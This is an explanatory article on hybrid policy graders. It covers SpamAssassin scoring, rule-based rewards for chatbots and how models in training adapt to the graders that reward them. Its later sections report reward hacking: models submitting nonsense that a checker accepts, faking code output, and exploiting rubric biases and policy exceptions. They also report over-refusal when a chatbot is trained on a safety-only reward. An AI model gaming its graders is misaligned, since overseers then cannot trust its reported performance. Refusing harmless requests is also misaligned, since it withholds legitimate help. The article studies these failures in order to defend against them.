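| Clears compliant items before review | Removed 85–99% of compliant comments while keeping at least 95% of violations |
| Acts on obvious violations without review | Caught 49–99.7% of violations at about 95% precision |
| Decides everything | Agreed with reviewers on 90–98% of comments |
| Checks reviewers' decisions | Disagreed with reviewers on 7.4% of comments |
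| Highlights key words for reviewers | Reviewers' recall rose 9 points and precision 11 points |

The first result was smaller in practice. For 30 days, Google ran the model on a live queue of user reports without acting on its verdicts. About 90% of the reports were mistaken. At 95% recall, the model could have removed 41.5% of the queue, or a little under half of the compliant items. The live model covered more than 20 policies in one prompt, and Thomas and colleagues had simplified those policies to favour recall, so it flagged more than necessary.

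The second result would also be worse in that queue. For hate speech, the model caught 61% of violations at 95% precision when half the comments were violations. If only 10% were, the same error rates would give a precision of about 69%, so nearly a third of the automatic removals would be wrong.

The highlighting result comes from live work, but it compares volunteers' decisions during two weeks with the feature with those from the two weeks before, without a separate control group. Highlights may also push reviewers towards the model's opinion. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which models decide easy cases and give human experts reasons in hard ones.

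Reviewers make mistakes too. When the researchers examined 400 of the disagreements between PaLM 2 and Google's reviewers, they sided with the reviewers on 43–52% of comments, depending on the policy, and with the model on 34–49%. The rest lacked context. The researchers weren't trained reviewers, so this is weak evidence about who was right, but it is a reason not to assume the human verdict is correct. If people judged 90% of the disagreements in the invented stream correctly instead of all of them, the system would catch 918 violations instead of 960, and its false alarms would rise from 2 to about 210.

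The builder also has to decide which uncertain items to send to a person. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, gave one model five different prompts, such as one that stressed preventing harm and one that stressed free expression. For each of 1,000 posts, they recorded whether at least four of the five verdicts matched and how similar the written reasons were. Similar reasons with different verdicts suggested that the dispute was about values rather than facts. Combining verdict agreement with the similarity of reasons identified posts that divide people with an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.66 for the spread of the votes alone. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a post that divides people above one that does not, and guessing scores 0.5.

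That method predicts where people will disagree, but not necessarily where a wrong decision would be serious. Yadav found that the System One model's own confidence was no better than chance at finding comments that divided people, with an AUROC of 0.46. The model's uncertainty across six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was obscene or threatening, scored 0.75. However, its own confidence was better at identifying which automatic decisions were serious enough to review. On another sample, the narrower questions had a much smaller advantage, 0.61 against 0.56, so builders should test both signals on their own data.

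Who should receive an item can depend on why the grader is uncertain. Bachar and colleagues let their moderation model answer "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition" as well as yes or no. Items marked "inconclusive evidence" go to senior reviewers, and those marked "inconclusive definition" go to the people who maintain the policy. If the bank's adjudicator cannot tell whether a reply about pensions counts as investment advice, a reviewer can settle that one reply, but the same question will come up again until someone changes clause (b).

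## Combining verdicts as points: from SpamAssassin to rule-based rewards

A veto or a cascade lets one grader's verdict settle the matter. Additive scoring lets several pieces of evidence settle it together. Each piece contributes points, and the grader compares the total with a threshold:

score = (points₁ × evidence₁) + (points₂ × evidence₂) + …

The evidence from a deterministic check is 1 if the check matches and 0 otherwise, while the evidence from a model can be a probability. Points can be negative when the evidence suggests an item is compliant.

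Suppose the bank flags a reply as a threat if it scores at least 3 points. A match on the phrase list adds 2 points, and the model adjudicator adds 4 times its probability that the reply contains a threat. A reply with a listed phrase and a probability of 0.4 scores 2 + 1.6 = 3.6 points, so the bank flags it, though neither signal would be enough alone. The scam warning also contains a listed phrase, but if the model gives it a probability of only 0.1, it scores 2.4 points and passes.

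A builder can guess the points or fit them to labelled items. The spam filter SpamAssassin made the second approach common.

### Adding a statistical filter to the rules

SpamAssassin is open-source software that runs hundreds of small tests on each email. Matt Sergeant, one of its lead developers, worked at MessageLabs, a company that filtered more than 10 million emails a day. In a 2003 talk, Sergeant, in *Internet Level Spam Detection and SpamAssassin 2.50*, gave rough figures for the methods then in use:

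| Method | "Accuracy" | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklists of senders' addresses | 0–60% | 10% |
| Phrase matching | 80% | 2% |
| SpamAssassin's weighted rules | 95% | 0.5% |
| Statistical filters | over 99% | 0.1% |

"Accuracy" here probably means the share of spam caught, since a filter that correctly passes 90% of legitimate mail cannot be wrong about everything.

A statistical filter counts how often each word or other feature has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, turns the counts into probabilities, and combines them into the probability that the whole message is spam. This works well for one person, because the filter learns what that person's mail looks like. MessageLabs customers had very different inboxes, and the figure fell to 80–95% on their live mail. Some customers wanted stock reports, marketing leaflets and special offers, so the shared filter learned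 from their mail that such messages were legitimate.

Sergeant's remedy was to combine the two methods. He first considered feeding the results of SpamAssassin's rules into the statistical filter as extra features, but this worked less well than the existing scores because the rules included too few signs of legitimate mail. The better method went the other way. It cut the filter's probability into bands and gave each band points, like any other rule:

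| Band begins at | Points |
|---|---|
| 0% | −4 |
| 1% | −2 |
| 10% | −0.5 |
| 20% | −0.1 |
| 70% | +0.1 |
| 80% | +0.5 |
| 90% | +2 |
| 99% | +4 |

With bands, the points don't have to rise in proportion to the percentage. A message at 85% gets only 0.4 points more than one at 75%, while a message at 99% gets 2 points more than one at 95%.

Sergeant trained on half of a collection of customers' live mail and tested on the other half. With the threshold raised from the usual 5 points to 7, the combined filter reached 99% accuracy and flagged 0.1% of legitimate mail, which was better than either method alone on this kind of mail. All the false positives came from a folder of newsletters and other mail with web-style formatting. Even at that rate, if one email in three was spam, as Sergeant estimated, MessageLabs would have wrongly flagged more than 6,000 messages a day.

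### How software chooses the points

At the time, SpamAssassin's developers set the rules' point values with a genetic algorithm. It starts with many sets of values, keeps those that make the fewest errors on labelled mail, and produces new sets by mixing and randomly altering the ones it kept. *10-Fold Cross Validation* (Mason, 2004) tested the method on about 42,000 messages, fitting the values on nine tenths of the mail, checking them on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every tenth had been used for checking. Using only rules that needed neither the statistical filter nor outside databases, SpamAssassin caught 94–96% of spam and flagged roughly 0.3–0.7% of legitimate mail. The ten runs took four days, and their results are close to Sergeant's rough figures for weighted rules.

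The algorithm could also choose scores that worked on old mail but looked unwise for new mail. In version 2.50, one setting subtracted 6.4 points for a message in the 10% band but added only 4.1 for one in the 90% band. SpamAssassin Bugzilla's *Some negative scores too low in 2.50 evolved scores* (2003) records the developers' decision to limit the negative scores, partly because spammers had begun to forge the signs of legitimate mail that earned them. The developers accepted slightly worse results on past mail to make the filter harder to fool. On one developer's mail, the share of spam caught fell from 87.7% to 86.7% and false positives rose from four to five.

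From version 3.0, a perceptron replaced the genetic algorithm. A perceptron is the simplest kind of neural network, and its weighted sum has the same form as SpamAssassin's score. Stern (2004), in *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, describes how it learns:

1. For each message, add the weights of the rules that matched to a constant called the bias. Call the total f.
2. Convert f into a number between 0 and 1: y = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)).
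3. Compare y with the label, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail: E = y × (1 − y) × (label − y).
4. Change the weight of every matching rule by E × learning rate / (number of matches + 1).
5. After 15 passes through the mail, convert the weights into points: points = −threshold × weight / bias.

Suppose a spam message matches three rules and y is only 0.4. Then E is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.144. With Stern's default learning rate of 2, the program raises each of the three weights by 0.072, without assessing which rules are better evidence of spam.

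The last step only rescales the weights into points. The perceptron's decision boundary is at f = 0, where the weights of the matching rules cancel the bias. If the bias is −2.5 and the threshold is 5, a weight of 1 becomes 2 points, and weights that add up to 2.5 become 5 points.

To reduce false positives, Stern's program gives extra copies of legitimate messages to the perceptron, with more copies of those that match many rules. By default, a legitimate message that matches three rules gets seven copies. The comments in the score file for SpamAssassin 3.0 (2004) give a target of about one false positive per 2,500 legitimate messages at the threshold of 5.

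The perceptron took about 15 seconds, while the genetic algorithm took hours, but collecting the labels remained slow. According to SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, about 15 volunteers sorted roughly a million of their own messages by hand. They ran the rules on their own computers and sent in logs of the matches, which the project largely trusted. Developers then voted on the new scores. The project did this infrequently because it took so much work.

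### Scoring one message by hand

In *SpammAssassin in 9.3 lets spam pass trhough*, a user on an openSUSE mailing list complained that SpamAssassin 3.0.2 had let through a spam message. The statistical filter had put the probability that it was spam at 99% or more. Five rules matched. The middle column below shows their points, and the last column shows the points SpamAssassin would have given the same rules if it had also been set to consult outside databases, such as blocklists.

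| Rule | What it indicates | Points, no outside databases | Points, with outside databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAYES_99 | Statistical filter at 99% or more | 4.070 | 1.886 |
| HTML_IMAGE_ONLY_24 | Images with little text | 0.787 | 0.502 |
| HTML_20_30 | 20–30% of the message is formatting code | 0.567 | 0.226 |
| HTML_MESSAGE | Contains formatting code | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| ALL_TRUSTED | Passed only through trusted computers | −2.867 | −3.300 |
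| Total | | 2.558 | −0.685 |

The threshold was 5, so the message passed. Without the ALL_TRUSTED rule, it would have scored 5.425 and been flagged. That rule should match only mail that never went through an untrusted computer. Spam from a stranger is unlikely to meet that condition, so the user's list of trusted computers was probably wrong. This one faulty check outweighed a statistical filter that was correct and very confident.

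### Why stronger evidence can get fewer points

With outside databases switched on, the scores from 2004 look absurd. A message that the statistical filter considered almost certain spam got fewer points than one it considered merely likely:

| Band | 2004, no outside databases | 2004, with outside databases | 2013, with outside databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAYES_80 | 3.608 | 2.087 | 2.0 |
| BAYES_95 | 3.514 | 2.063 | 3.0 |
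| BAYES_99 | 4.070 | 1.886 | 3.5 |

SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* gives two reasons why a higher band can get fewer points than a lower one. The fitting program treats the bands as unrelated rules, so their points don't have to rise in order. A message in the top band also usually matches many other rules, so its total is high enough anyway, and the program can lower the top band's points to protect the occasional legitimate message that lands there by mistake.

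To illustrate the second reason with an invented example, suppose every spam message matches both rule A and rule B, and one legitimate newsletter matches only A. If A is worth 5 points and B none, the filter catches all the spam but also flags the newsletter. If A is worth 2 and B is worth 3, it still catches all the spam, and the newsletter passes with 2 points. Rule A is as good a detector as before, but it is worth fewer points because B also adds points to every spam message.

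This makes single weights easy to misread. The statistical filter was usually right at high probabilities, and many other rules matched the same messages, but an auditor who saw 1.886 beside BAYES_99 might conclude that the filter was unreliable there. An auditor can measure what a rule contributes by removing it, refitting the other points and counting how many more errors the grader makes. Removing it without refitting can exaggerate its importance, because the remaining points were set with the rule in place. SpamAssassin kept four sets of scores for the same reason, one for each combination of the statistical filter and the outside databases being on or off.

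Later the developers stopped using software to fit the bands' points. In SpamAssassin's 2013 score file, those points are set by hand and rise from each band to the next, while software still fits the scores of most other rules around them. This probably lowers accuracy on the training mail a little, but the scores are easier to explain and more reliable when other rules fail to match.

Setting points by hand has risks. In February 2014, mail administrators traced several days of trouble to BAYES_999, a new top band in SpamAssassin's statistical filter. Kalnozols (2014), in *spamassassin*, found the Bayes scores in the configuration file and added an entry for the new band. SpamAssassin gives any rule without a listed score 1 point by default, so the filter had probably been giving the most obvious spam 1 point instead of 3.5.

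### Points as a reward for a chatbot

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI used the same kind of sum to train chatbots. They started from a common training method in which the reward comes from a "reward model", which is trained on people's comparisons of answers. Theirs was trained only on judgments of helpfulness, so it could score a helpful answer to a dangerous request higher than a refusal.

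Their policy sorted requests by whether they required a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal (for example, when a user asked about methods of self-harm), or a full answer. Mu and colleagues broke the policy into propositions, such as "contains a short apology" and "criticises the user's request". A language model received each proposition with a few examples and answered yes or no. Software then used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" to estimate how likely the proposition was to be true.

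A linear model adds these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight, to the reward model's score:

total reward = reward model's score + (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + …

In rule-based rewards, a high total is good, unlike in SpamAssassin. There is also no threshold, because training depends only on which answers are better and by how much.

Fitting the weights requires pairs of answers whose correct order is known. Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these could be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. The policy determines their order, so nobody had to rank them by hand. The fitting program then minimises a "hinge loss", averaged over all the pairs:

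loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. Otherwise it equals the shortfall.

Suppose a user asks for malicious software, and the chatbot has three possible answers. The weights in this invented example are +1 for refusing, −2 for criticising the user and −3 for forbidden content:

| Answer | Reward model | Refuses | Criticises | Forbidden content | Total |
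|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.35 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| Working malware | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.97 | −0.99 |

The sum for the polite refusal is 0.5 + 0.98 − 0.10 − 0.03 = 1.35. The reward model alone would have ranked the malware first, but adding the weighted propositions reverses the order. The scolding refusal beats the malware by only 0.91, so that pair still has a loss of 0.09, and the program would adjust the weights slightly.

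The real model had 18 to 23 inputs, depending on the type of request. Five were probabilities that the answer belonged to a class, such as "ideal" or "contains forbidden content". Software calculated these by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions. They let the sum reward a combination, such as an apology with a refusal and nothing else. Fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of request were enough.

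### What the rule-based rewards achieved

People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the yes-or-no prompts. Larger grading models were much more accurate with those prompts. Averaged over the propositions, accuracy was 44% for the smallest of four models, which is worse than random guessing, then 68%, 75% and 94% for the largest. These figures may be slightly high because the researchers tuned the prompts on the same 518 answers.

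The average also covers large differences between questions. The largest model was right 83% of the time about whether an answer fully complied with the request, and 99.6% of the time about whether it contained threatening language. The 99.6% is less impressive than it looks, because threats were probably rare. The smallest model scored 2.9% on that question, which suggests that it nearly always answered "yes" and that only about 3% of the answers contained a threat. If so, a grader that always answered "no" would have scored about 97%.

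Mu and colleagues compared three large chatbots. One had trained only for helpfulness, one also on people's ratings of answers to safety-related prompts, and one with the rule-based rewards. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them:

| Training | Unsafe answers | Safe requests refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 95.8 |
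| Human safety data | 0.0% | 15.3% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here combines the share of answers that were safe with the share of safe requests that the chatbot did not refuse. It weights the two equally, which favours the rule-based rewards. The chatbot trained on human safety data gave no unsafe answers, and it was the best of the three if a percentage point of unsafe answers is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a point of needless refusals.

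The lead over the helpfulness-only chatbot, 97.1 against 95.8, is small enough to be chance. A test on 790 unsafe prompts from real users is more convincing. Llama Guard 2, a classifier that was not used in the training, classified 14% of the helpfulness-only chatbot's answers as unsafe, compared with 5% for the chatbot trained with rule-based rewards and 1% for the one trained on human data.

The researchers discovered only after training that their human data had too few examples labelling a refusal as the wrong answer, so the first chatbot trained on it refused every safe request in the test. They added more of these examples and trained again, and the table uses the corrected version. Better human labels might have reduced needless refusals further, so the comparison does not prove that rules are inherently better than human ratings. It does illustrate how much easier rules are to correct,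 since changing a proposition's prompt affects every later score at once, while filling a gap in human labels may take weeks.

Fitted weights mainly improved the balance between the two errors. On medium-sized chatbots, Mu and colleagues also tried simple weights set by hand, from +1 for an ideal answer to −1 for forbidden content, and then the same weights multiplied by ten:

| Weights | Unsafe answers | Safe requests refused |
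|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Set by hand | 3.8% | 9.7% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 1.4% | 12.3% |

(The paper's appendix appears to swap two column headings, so these figures follow the description in its text.) A builder without enough data to fit weights can therefore start with sensible guesses and scale them all to make the chatbot more cautious.

### Extracting the rules automatically

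Mu and colleagues wrote their propositions by hand. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) instead used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to extract rules from examples of preferred and rejected answers. The model explained why each preferred answer was better, turned its explanations into rules and merged the duplicates, which left 1–2% of the original rules. A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, then checked each new answer against every rule. *AUTORULE* rescaled the share of rules satisfied and added it to the reward model's score, so every rule had the same weight.

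A chatbot trained this way beat GPT-4's answers in 21.6% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, after a correction for length, compared with 16.8% for the best baseline. The rules may not account for all of the improvement, because the checking model was also instructed to pass only concise answers. Its verdicts were also inconsistent. When Wang and Xiong asked it the same question 100 times, on average about one answer in six differed from the majority. The rules concerned general quality, such as clarity, and equal weights suit that purpose better than policy compliance. With 20 equally weighted rules, leaking a card number would lower the score no more than writing an unclear sentence.

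### What a sum cannot enforce

Unequal weights do not fully solve that problem, because enough evidence on one side of a sum can outweigh any evidence on the other. If the reward model had scored the malware 5.5 instead of 2, the malware's total would have been 2.51, and it would have ranked above the polite refusal.

SpamAssassin approximates a prohibition by using a very large score. In its 2013 score file, a message gains 100 points if its sender is on the user's blacklist and loses 100 if the sender is on the whitelist, and refitting never changes these scores. This works as long as the other rules' scores cannot add up to nearly 100. But if a sender is on both lists, the two scores cancel out and the result depends on the ordinary rules. For the bank's ban on card numbers, an override outside the sum is safer, because no other score can cancel it.

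Rare violations are a further reason to set some points by hand. When a check matches only two or three labelled items, a fitting program has little data for setting its points, however serious the violation. SpamAssassin's developers scored many of their rarest tests by hand.

A sum also handles exceptions badly. Suppose the bank sets the threshold at 5 and translates its whole policy into points:

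- A card number, an investment topic or threatening language adds 5.
- A risk notice or a quotation that reports a threat subtracts 5.

Each clause works by itself. An investment answer scores 5 without the risk notice and 0 with it. But a reply that threatens a customer and includes the notice scores 5 − 5 = 0, so it passes. The notice was meant to satisfy clause (b), but its −5 also cancels the 5 points for breaching clause (c).

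The remedy is to apply each exception before adding any points. Code can check for "investment topic without a notice" and "threat that is not a quotation" separately and give each 5 points, so a notice doesn't affect the points for a threat. The sum then gives the same verdicts as the formula of ands and ors, so the bank gains nothing from using points for clauses this clear-cut. Points are more useful for deciding a single uncertain question, such as whether a reply contains a threat, where a phrase match, a model's probability and the customer's earlier messages each provide some evidence but none is conclusive.

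## When the graded party adapts: spammers and models in training

The error rates in the earlier sections mostly come from fixed sets of items that were not written in response to the grader being tested. Once a grader is in use, senders and users notice what gets through and change what they write. A model in training also changes, because its training rewards whatever the grader accepts. A test set collected before these changes contains few of the items that result from them, so a grader can do well on the test and badly afterwards.

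### How spammers adapted

Spammers were adapting to email filters before models in training adapted to graders. When filters searched for listed words, spammers disguised the words. They got past statistical filters by adding harmless text to outweigh the suspicious words. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu) covers 5.1 million spam emails from 1998 to 2013 and describes an "arms-race" in which spam changed continually.

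Some spamming techniques persist. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman ran SpamAssassin's tests on 169,274 spam messages collected over five years to look for techniques that died out and ones that lasted. When a rule matches less and less mail, its owner can't tell from the count alone whether spammers have given up the technique or found a version that the rule misses. If the owner deletes the rule, spammers may also return to the old technique.

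A model in training can adapt to its grader much more easily than a spammer can adapt to a filter, because the model gets a score for every answer over hundreds of rounds. The spammer has to infer what the filter does from which messages arrive.

### Answer-checkers for mathematics

The best measurements of a hybrid grader under this pressure come from mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies checkers that compare a model's answer with an answer key. It counts a correct answer as a positive, whereas policy grading counts a violation as one. A *wrong acceptance*, which rewards an incorrect answer, therefore corresponds to a missed violation, and a *wrong rejection* of a correct answer corresponds to a wrongful block.

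The first test covered three rule-based checkers, run on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct. But the simplest checker recognised only 86% of the correct answers, and the other two 92–93%. One correct answer was rejected because it gave an angle as 45° where the key had π/4. The checkers recognised a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, which could solve complex questions whose answers the rules misjudged. A set of rules can therefore get worse as the graded model improves, even if the model doesn't exploit the rules.

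Huang and colleagues then built a hybrid:

```
if rules accept the answer:
    accept
else:
    follow the model
```

With a small language model in the second position, recall rose by about 3 points, to 96%. The share of accepted answers that were wrong also rose, from roughly 0.5% to 2%. Next they used different checkers to train Qwen2.5-7B, and measured its average score on six mathematics benchmarks:

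| Checker used in training | Best benchmark average |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 |
| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Rules, then a small language model | 57.3 |
| Rules, then the same small model after fine-tuning | 55.6 |

On answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the checker's precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%, which should have made it the best of these graders. It worked for about 450 training steps. Then the rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues used as an independent reference, found fewer and fewer correct answers. The model in training had learned to submit meaningless answers that the checker accepted. In a similar run on general science questions, the trained model scored 35.9%, compared with 41.4% when trained with rules alone and 36.4% before any training.

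Fine-tuning doesn't always cause this. Huang and colleagues also tried xVerify, a fine-tuned classifier that returns a verdict without written reasoning, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the reference throughout training. They also tested checkers directly with 13 kinds of nonsense or manipulative answers. On the six kinds for which they highlight results, the exploited checker's worst rate of wrong acceptance was 35%, compared with about 1% for xVerify. This is likely because a checker that reasons in text can pick up a misleading suggestion from the answer and build on it, while a direct classifier has no intermediate text to influence. A much smaller version of xVerify resisted equally well in this test, so size is probably not the explanation.

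The small model that produced the 57.3 was also vulnerable. Some kinds of nonsense fooled it about a quarter of the time, but the model in training never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training wasn't capable enough to find the weakness. If so, one training run without exploitation is weak evidence of what would happen with a stronger model.

### The route from rejection to acceptance

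In this hybrid, a wrong answer earns a reward if either the rules or the model accepts it. The rules accept almost no wrong answers, so nearly all the undeserved rewards come from the model. A second grader that can only overturn rejections may correct many wrong rejections, but it can also add wrong acceptances and cannot remove any.

Training then makes those mistakes more common. Huang and colleagues used a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from how they compare:

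advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

A positive advantage makes similar answers more likely. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard question. Seven fail, and the eighth is nonsense that the checker accepts. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the nonsense gets an advantage of about 2.6. If four of the eight had passed, each passing answer would have an advantage of 1. Training therefore reinforces a rare, wrongly accepted answer to a hard question especially strongly, and the checker's error rate rises even though nobody has changed the checker.

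The same arrangement exists in policy grading wherever a model can excuse what a check has blocked. If the bank let its adjudicator excuse card numbers that belong to the customer, an assistant in training could learn to describe every card number as the customer's. If the adjudicator could only add blocks, that description would not lift the check's block.

A policy's own exceptions can open the same kind of route. In the bank's formula, a "yes" to either Q (the reply quotes a threat in order to report it) or N (the reply contains the risk notice) changes the verdict from violation to compliant. Plain code checks N, so an assistant could learn to include the notice and play it down in the next sentence. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a similar failure with a deterministic checker for logic puzzles. The task was to find a general rule, but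 the checker tested only the labels that the rule should produce. One model trained this way listed labels without finding a rule on up to 74% of hard puzzles.

Policy checks are also easier to game than mathematical ones because a phrase list accepts anything that doesn't match it, whereas an answer-checker rejects anything that doesn't match the key. A model in training can therefore get past the list with any other wording. Letting a grader model block responses that the list accepts narrows that gap, which is a good reason to use one despite the problem it causes.

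### When training teaches refusal

That problem is over-refusal. If a grader only ever blocks, the safest reply is one that does nothing. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes what happened when Alibaba's Qwen team trained a small chatbot with a moderation model as the grader. The chatbot earned 1 point if Qwen3Guard judged both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The team then tried a second reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals:

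| Training | Safe, according to WildGuard | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Safety reward only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Safety, helpfulness and refusal penalty | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones, so a high refusal rate is partly appropriate. But if the 96.6% refusal rate covers all the prompts, the chatbot must have refused at least 135 of the harmless ones, or 64%. The second reward nearly eliminated refusals, but how much safety was lost depends on which judge is right. WildGuard's ratings showed almost no loss, whereas Qwen3-235B classified more than one answer in eight as not safe.

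The second reward started from a helpfulness score and capped it at −10 for unsafe content and at −5 for a refusal, rather than adding up the three objectives. This avoids a weakness that a model in training can learn to exploit in the previous section's sums. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains how, under a sum, the model can fail a critical criterion and recover the reward on easier ones.

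The balance between the penalties also matters. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model swung between over-refusal and unsafe compliance when the penalties for the two had nearly equal weights, and recommends weighting safety much more heavily. Another remedy is to change the training prompts. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) mixes in harmless and ambiguous requests and rewards the model for completing them, while a separate reward covers safety on harmful requests. The bank could similarly add prompts in which customers ask whether a threatening message is a scam, so that the assistant loses reward if it refuses to discuss the message.

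### Random and systematic errors

Training can tolerate many grading errors if they are random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the answer is right. The probability of a systematic error also depends on some feature of the question or answer, such as a keyword. A model can learn to produce or avoid such a feature, which lets it exploit systematic errors but not random ones.

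For random errors, Gupta and Joshi describe a simple measure of how much useful signal remains:

J = 1 − wrong-acceptance rate − wrong-rejection rate

The invented adjudicator from the first section misses 10% of violations and flags 2% of compliant items, so its J is 0.88. One theoretical analysis predicts that a model learns at a rate proportional to J, learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, but a Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed.

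*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error by adding faults to an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker. Random errors mostly slowed training down. A checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word could do far more damage, depending on the word. Gupta and Joshi report that final accuracy was 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". Models that learned to begin with "Certainly" still did most of the arithmetic properly, while those trained with "python" wrote imitation code and made up its output.

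The checker's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. In another test, the checker accepted answers close to the right one. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the accepted range to one side of the right answer, the checker wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start, but the results at the end were worse, probably because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

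Wrong rejections were much less harmful. One checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all the correct ones. A Qwen model trained with it learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. That is a success in arithmetic, where only the number matters, but in policy grading, avoiding whatever the grader wrongly rejects can be harmful, as when the bank's assistant stops quoting scam messages.

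Using a trustworthy checker on every tenth step largely rescued the runs that had stalled, but the runs that collapsed needed it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the habit that fooled the faulty checker and combined it with correct work.

### From mathematics to written policies

Much of this evidence comes from a narrow range of tests. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a model, of which 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The 99% precision figure depends on an answer key, and no such key exists for whether a reply is threatening. The 450 steps before exploitation began are specific to one checker and one model. xVerify's resistance is encouraging, but xVerify compares two short answers, which is easier than interpreting a policy.

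The general pattern appears in grading against written criteria, which is much closer to policy grading. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with a language model deciding which criteria each answer met. Before training, the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria. During training with this grader, they checked only the criteria that an answer had just started to get credit for. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of those credits at first and 65% by the end. With a stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

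Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or was merely on the right topic. The first kind is another reason to split a policy clause into single propositions.

A better grader can't repair incomplete criteria. Even when the model was trained with the stronger grader, judges that used no criteria generally preferred the original model's answers. The criteria mostly rewarded answers for including things, so the trained model's answers became more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The bank's assistant could likewise satisfy all three clauses perfectly and still become worse at anything they leave out.

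It is hard to predict how soon a model will find a weakness in its grader. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a grader artificial preferences, such as one for answers that praised themselves, each worth the same bonus. The model exploited the preference in six of eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps, and never did in the other two. It tended to find a preference sooner when the favoured feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. On the medical benchmark, the model trained with the grader that favoured self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for the model trained without any added preference.

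So the evidence from mathematics gives fairly good support to the design advice to limit which components can excuse a violation and not to choose a training grader on test accuracy alone. It does not provide error rates that a policy team could reuse.

### Testing a checker with generated cases

Exploitable mistakes are rare in ordinary data, so a builder has to create them deliberately. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this before training begins. Its software takes tasks with known answers and alters the answers so that they are either wrong or still right but in a different form. It then runs a loose checker and a stricter one on the same cases. The most useful cases are those that only the loose checker accepts, because each points to a specific missing test.

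Ray planted common programming mistakes in the loose checkers, which then accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none. These rates are weak evidence about real checkers, since the bugs were deliberate and the strict versions served as the standard. The method works well for showing which repair matters. For tool calls, checking the tool's name reduced wrong acceptances from 87% to 75%. Checking the values sent to the tool reduced them to 37%, and three smaller repairs removed the rest.

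Ray also ran existing open-source checkers. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all with the same fault. Another, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. A builder should therefore count unreadable cases separately from rejected ones.

The bank could adapt the method as follows:

1. Write replies for which the answer to each proposition is known.
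2. Change one fact at a time. Turn a quoted threat into the assistant's own, remove the risk notice, or keep the notice and contradict it.
3. Run the current grader and a stricter version, and read the replies on which they disagree.
4. Fix the grader, then test it on kinds of change that nobody used while fixing it.

The set also needs plenty of compliant replies, because a grader that blocks everything would pass a test made only of violations. Ray's tool-call and program tests contained no correct answers, so they could not measure wrong rejections. The written criteria may need the same treatment as the code. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in the criteria before training starts, to complement defences that work during training.

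Testing beforehand can't cover everything a model will try, so the bank should also keep checking during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training grader and a stronger model from a different family score the same answers every 20 steps, and the researchers track the gap between their scores. A growing gap is a warning that the reward has stopped measuring quality. The stronger model can be fooled too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the trained model's answers also fooled the reference judge, so people should still read some of the highest-scoring replies.

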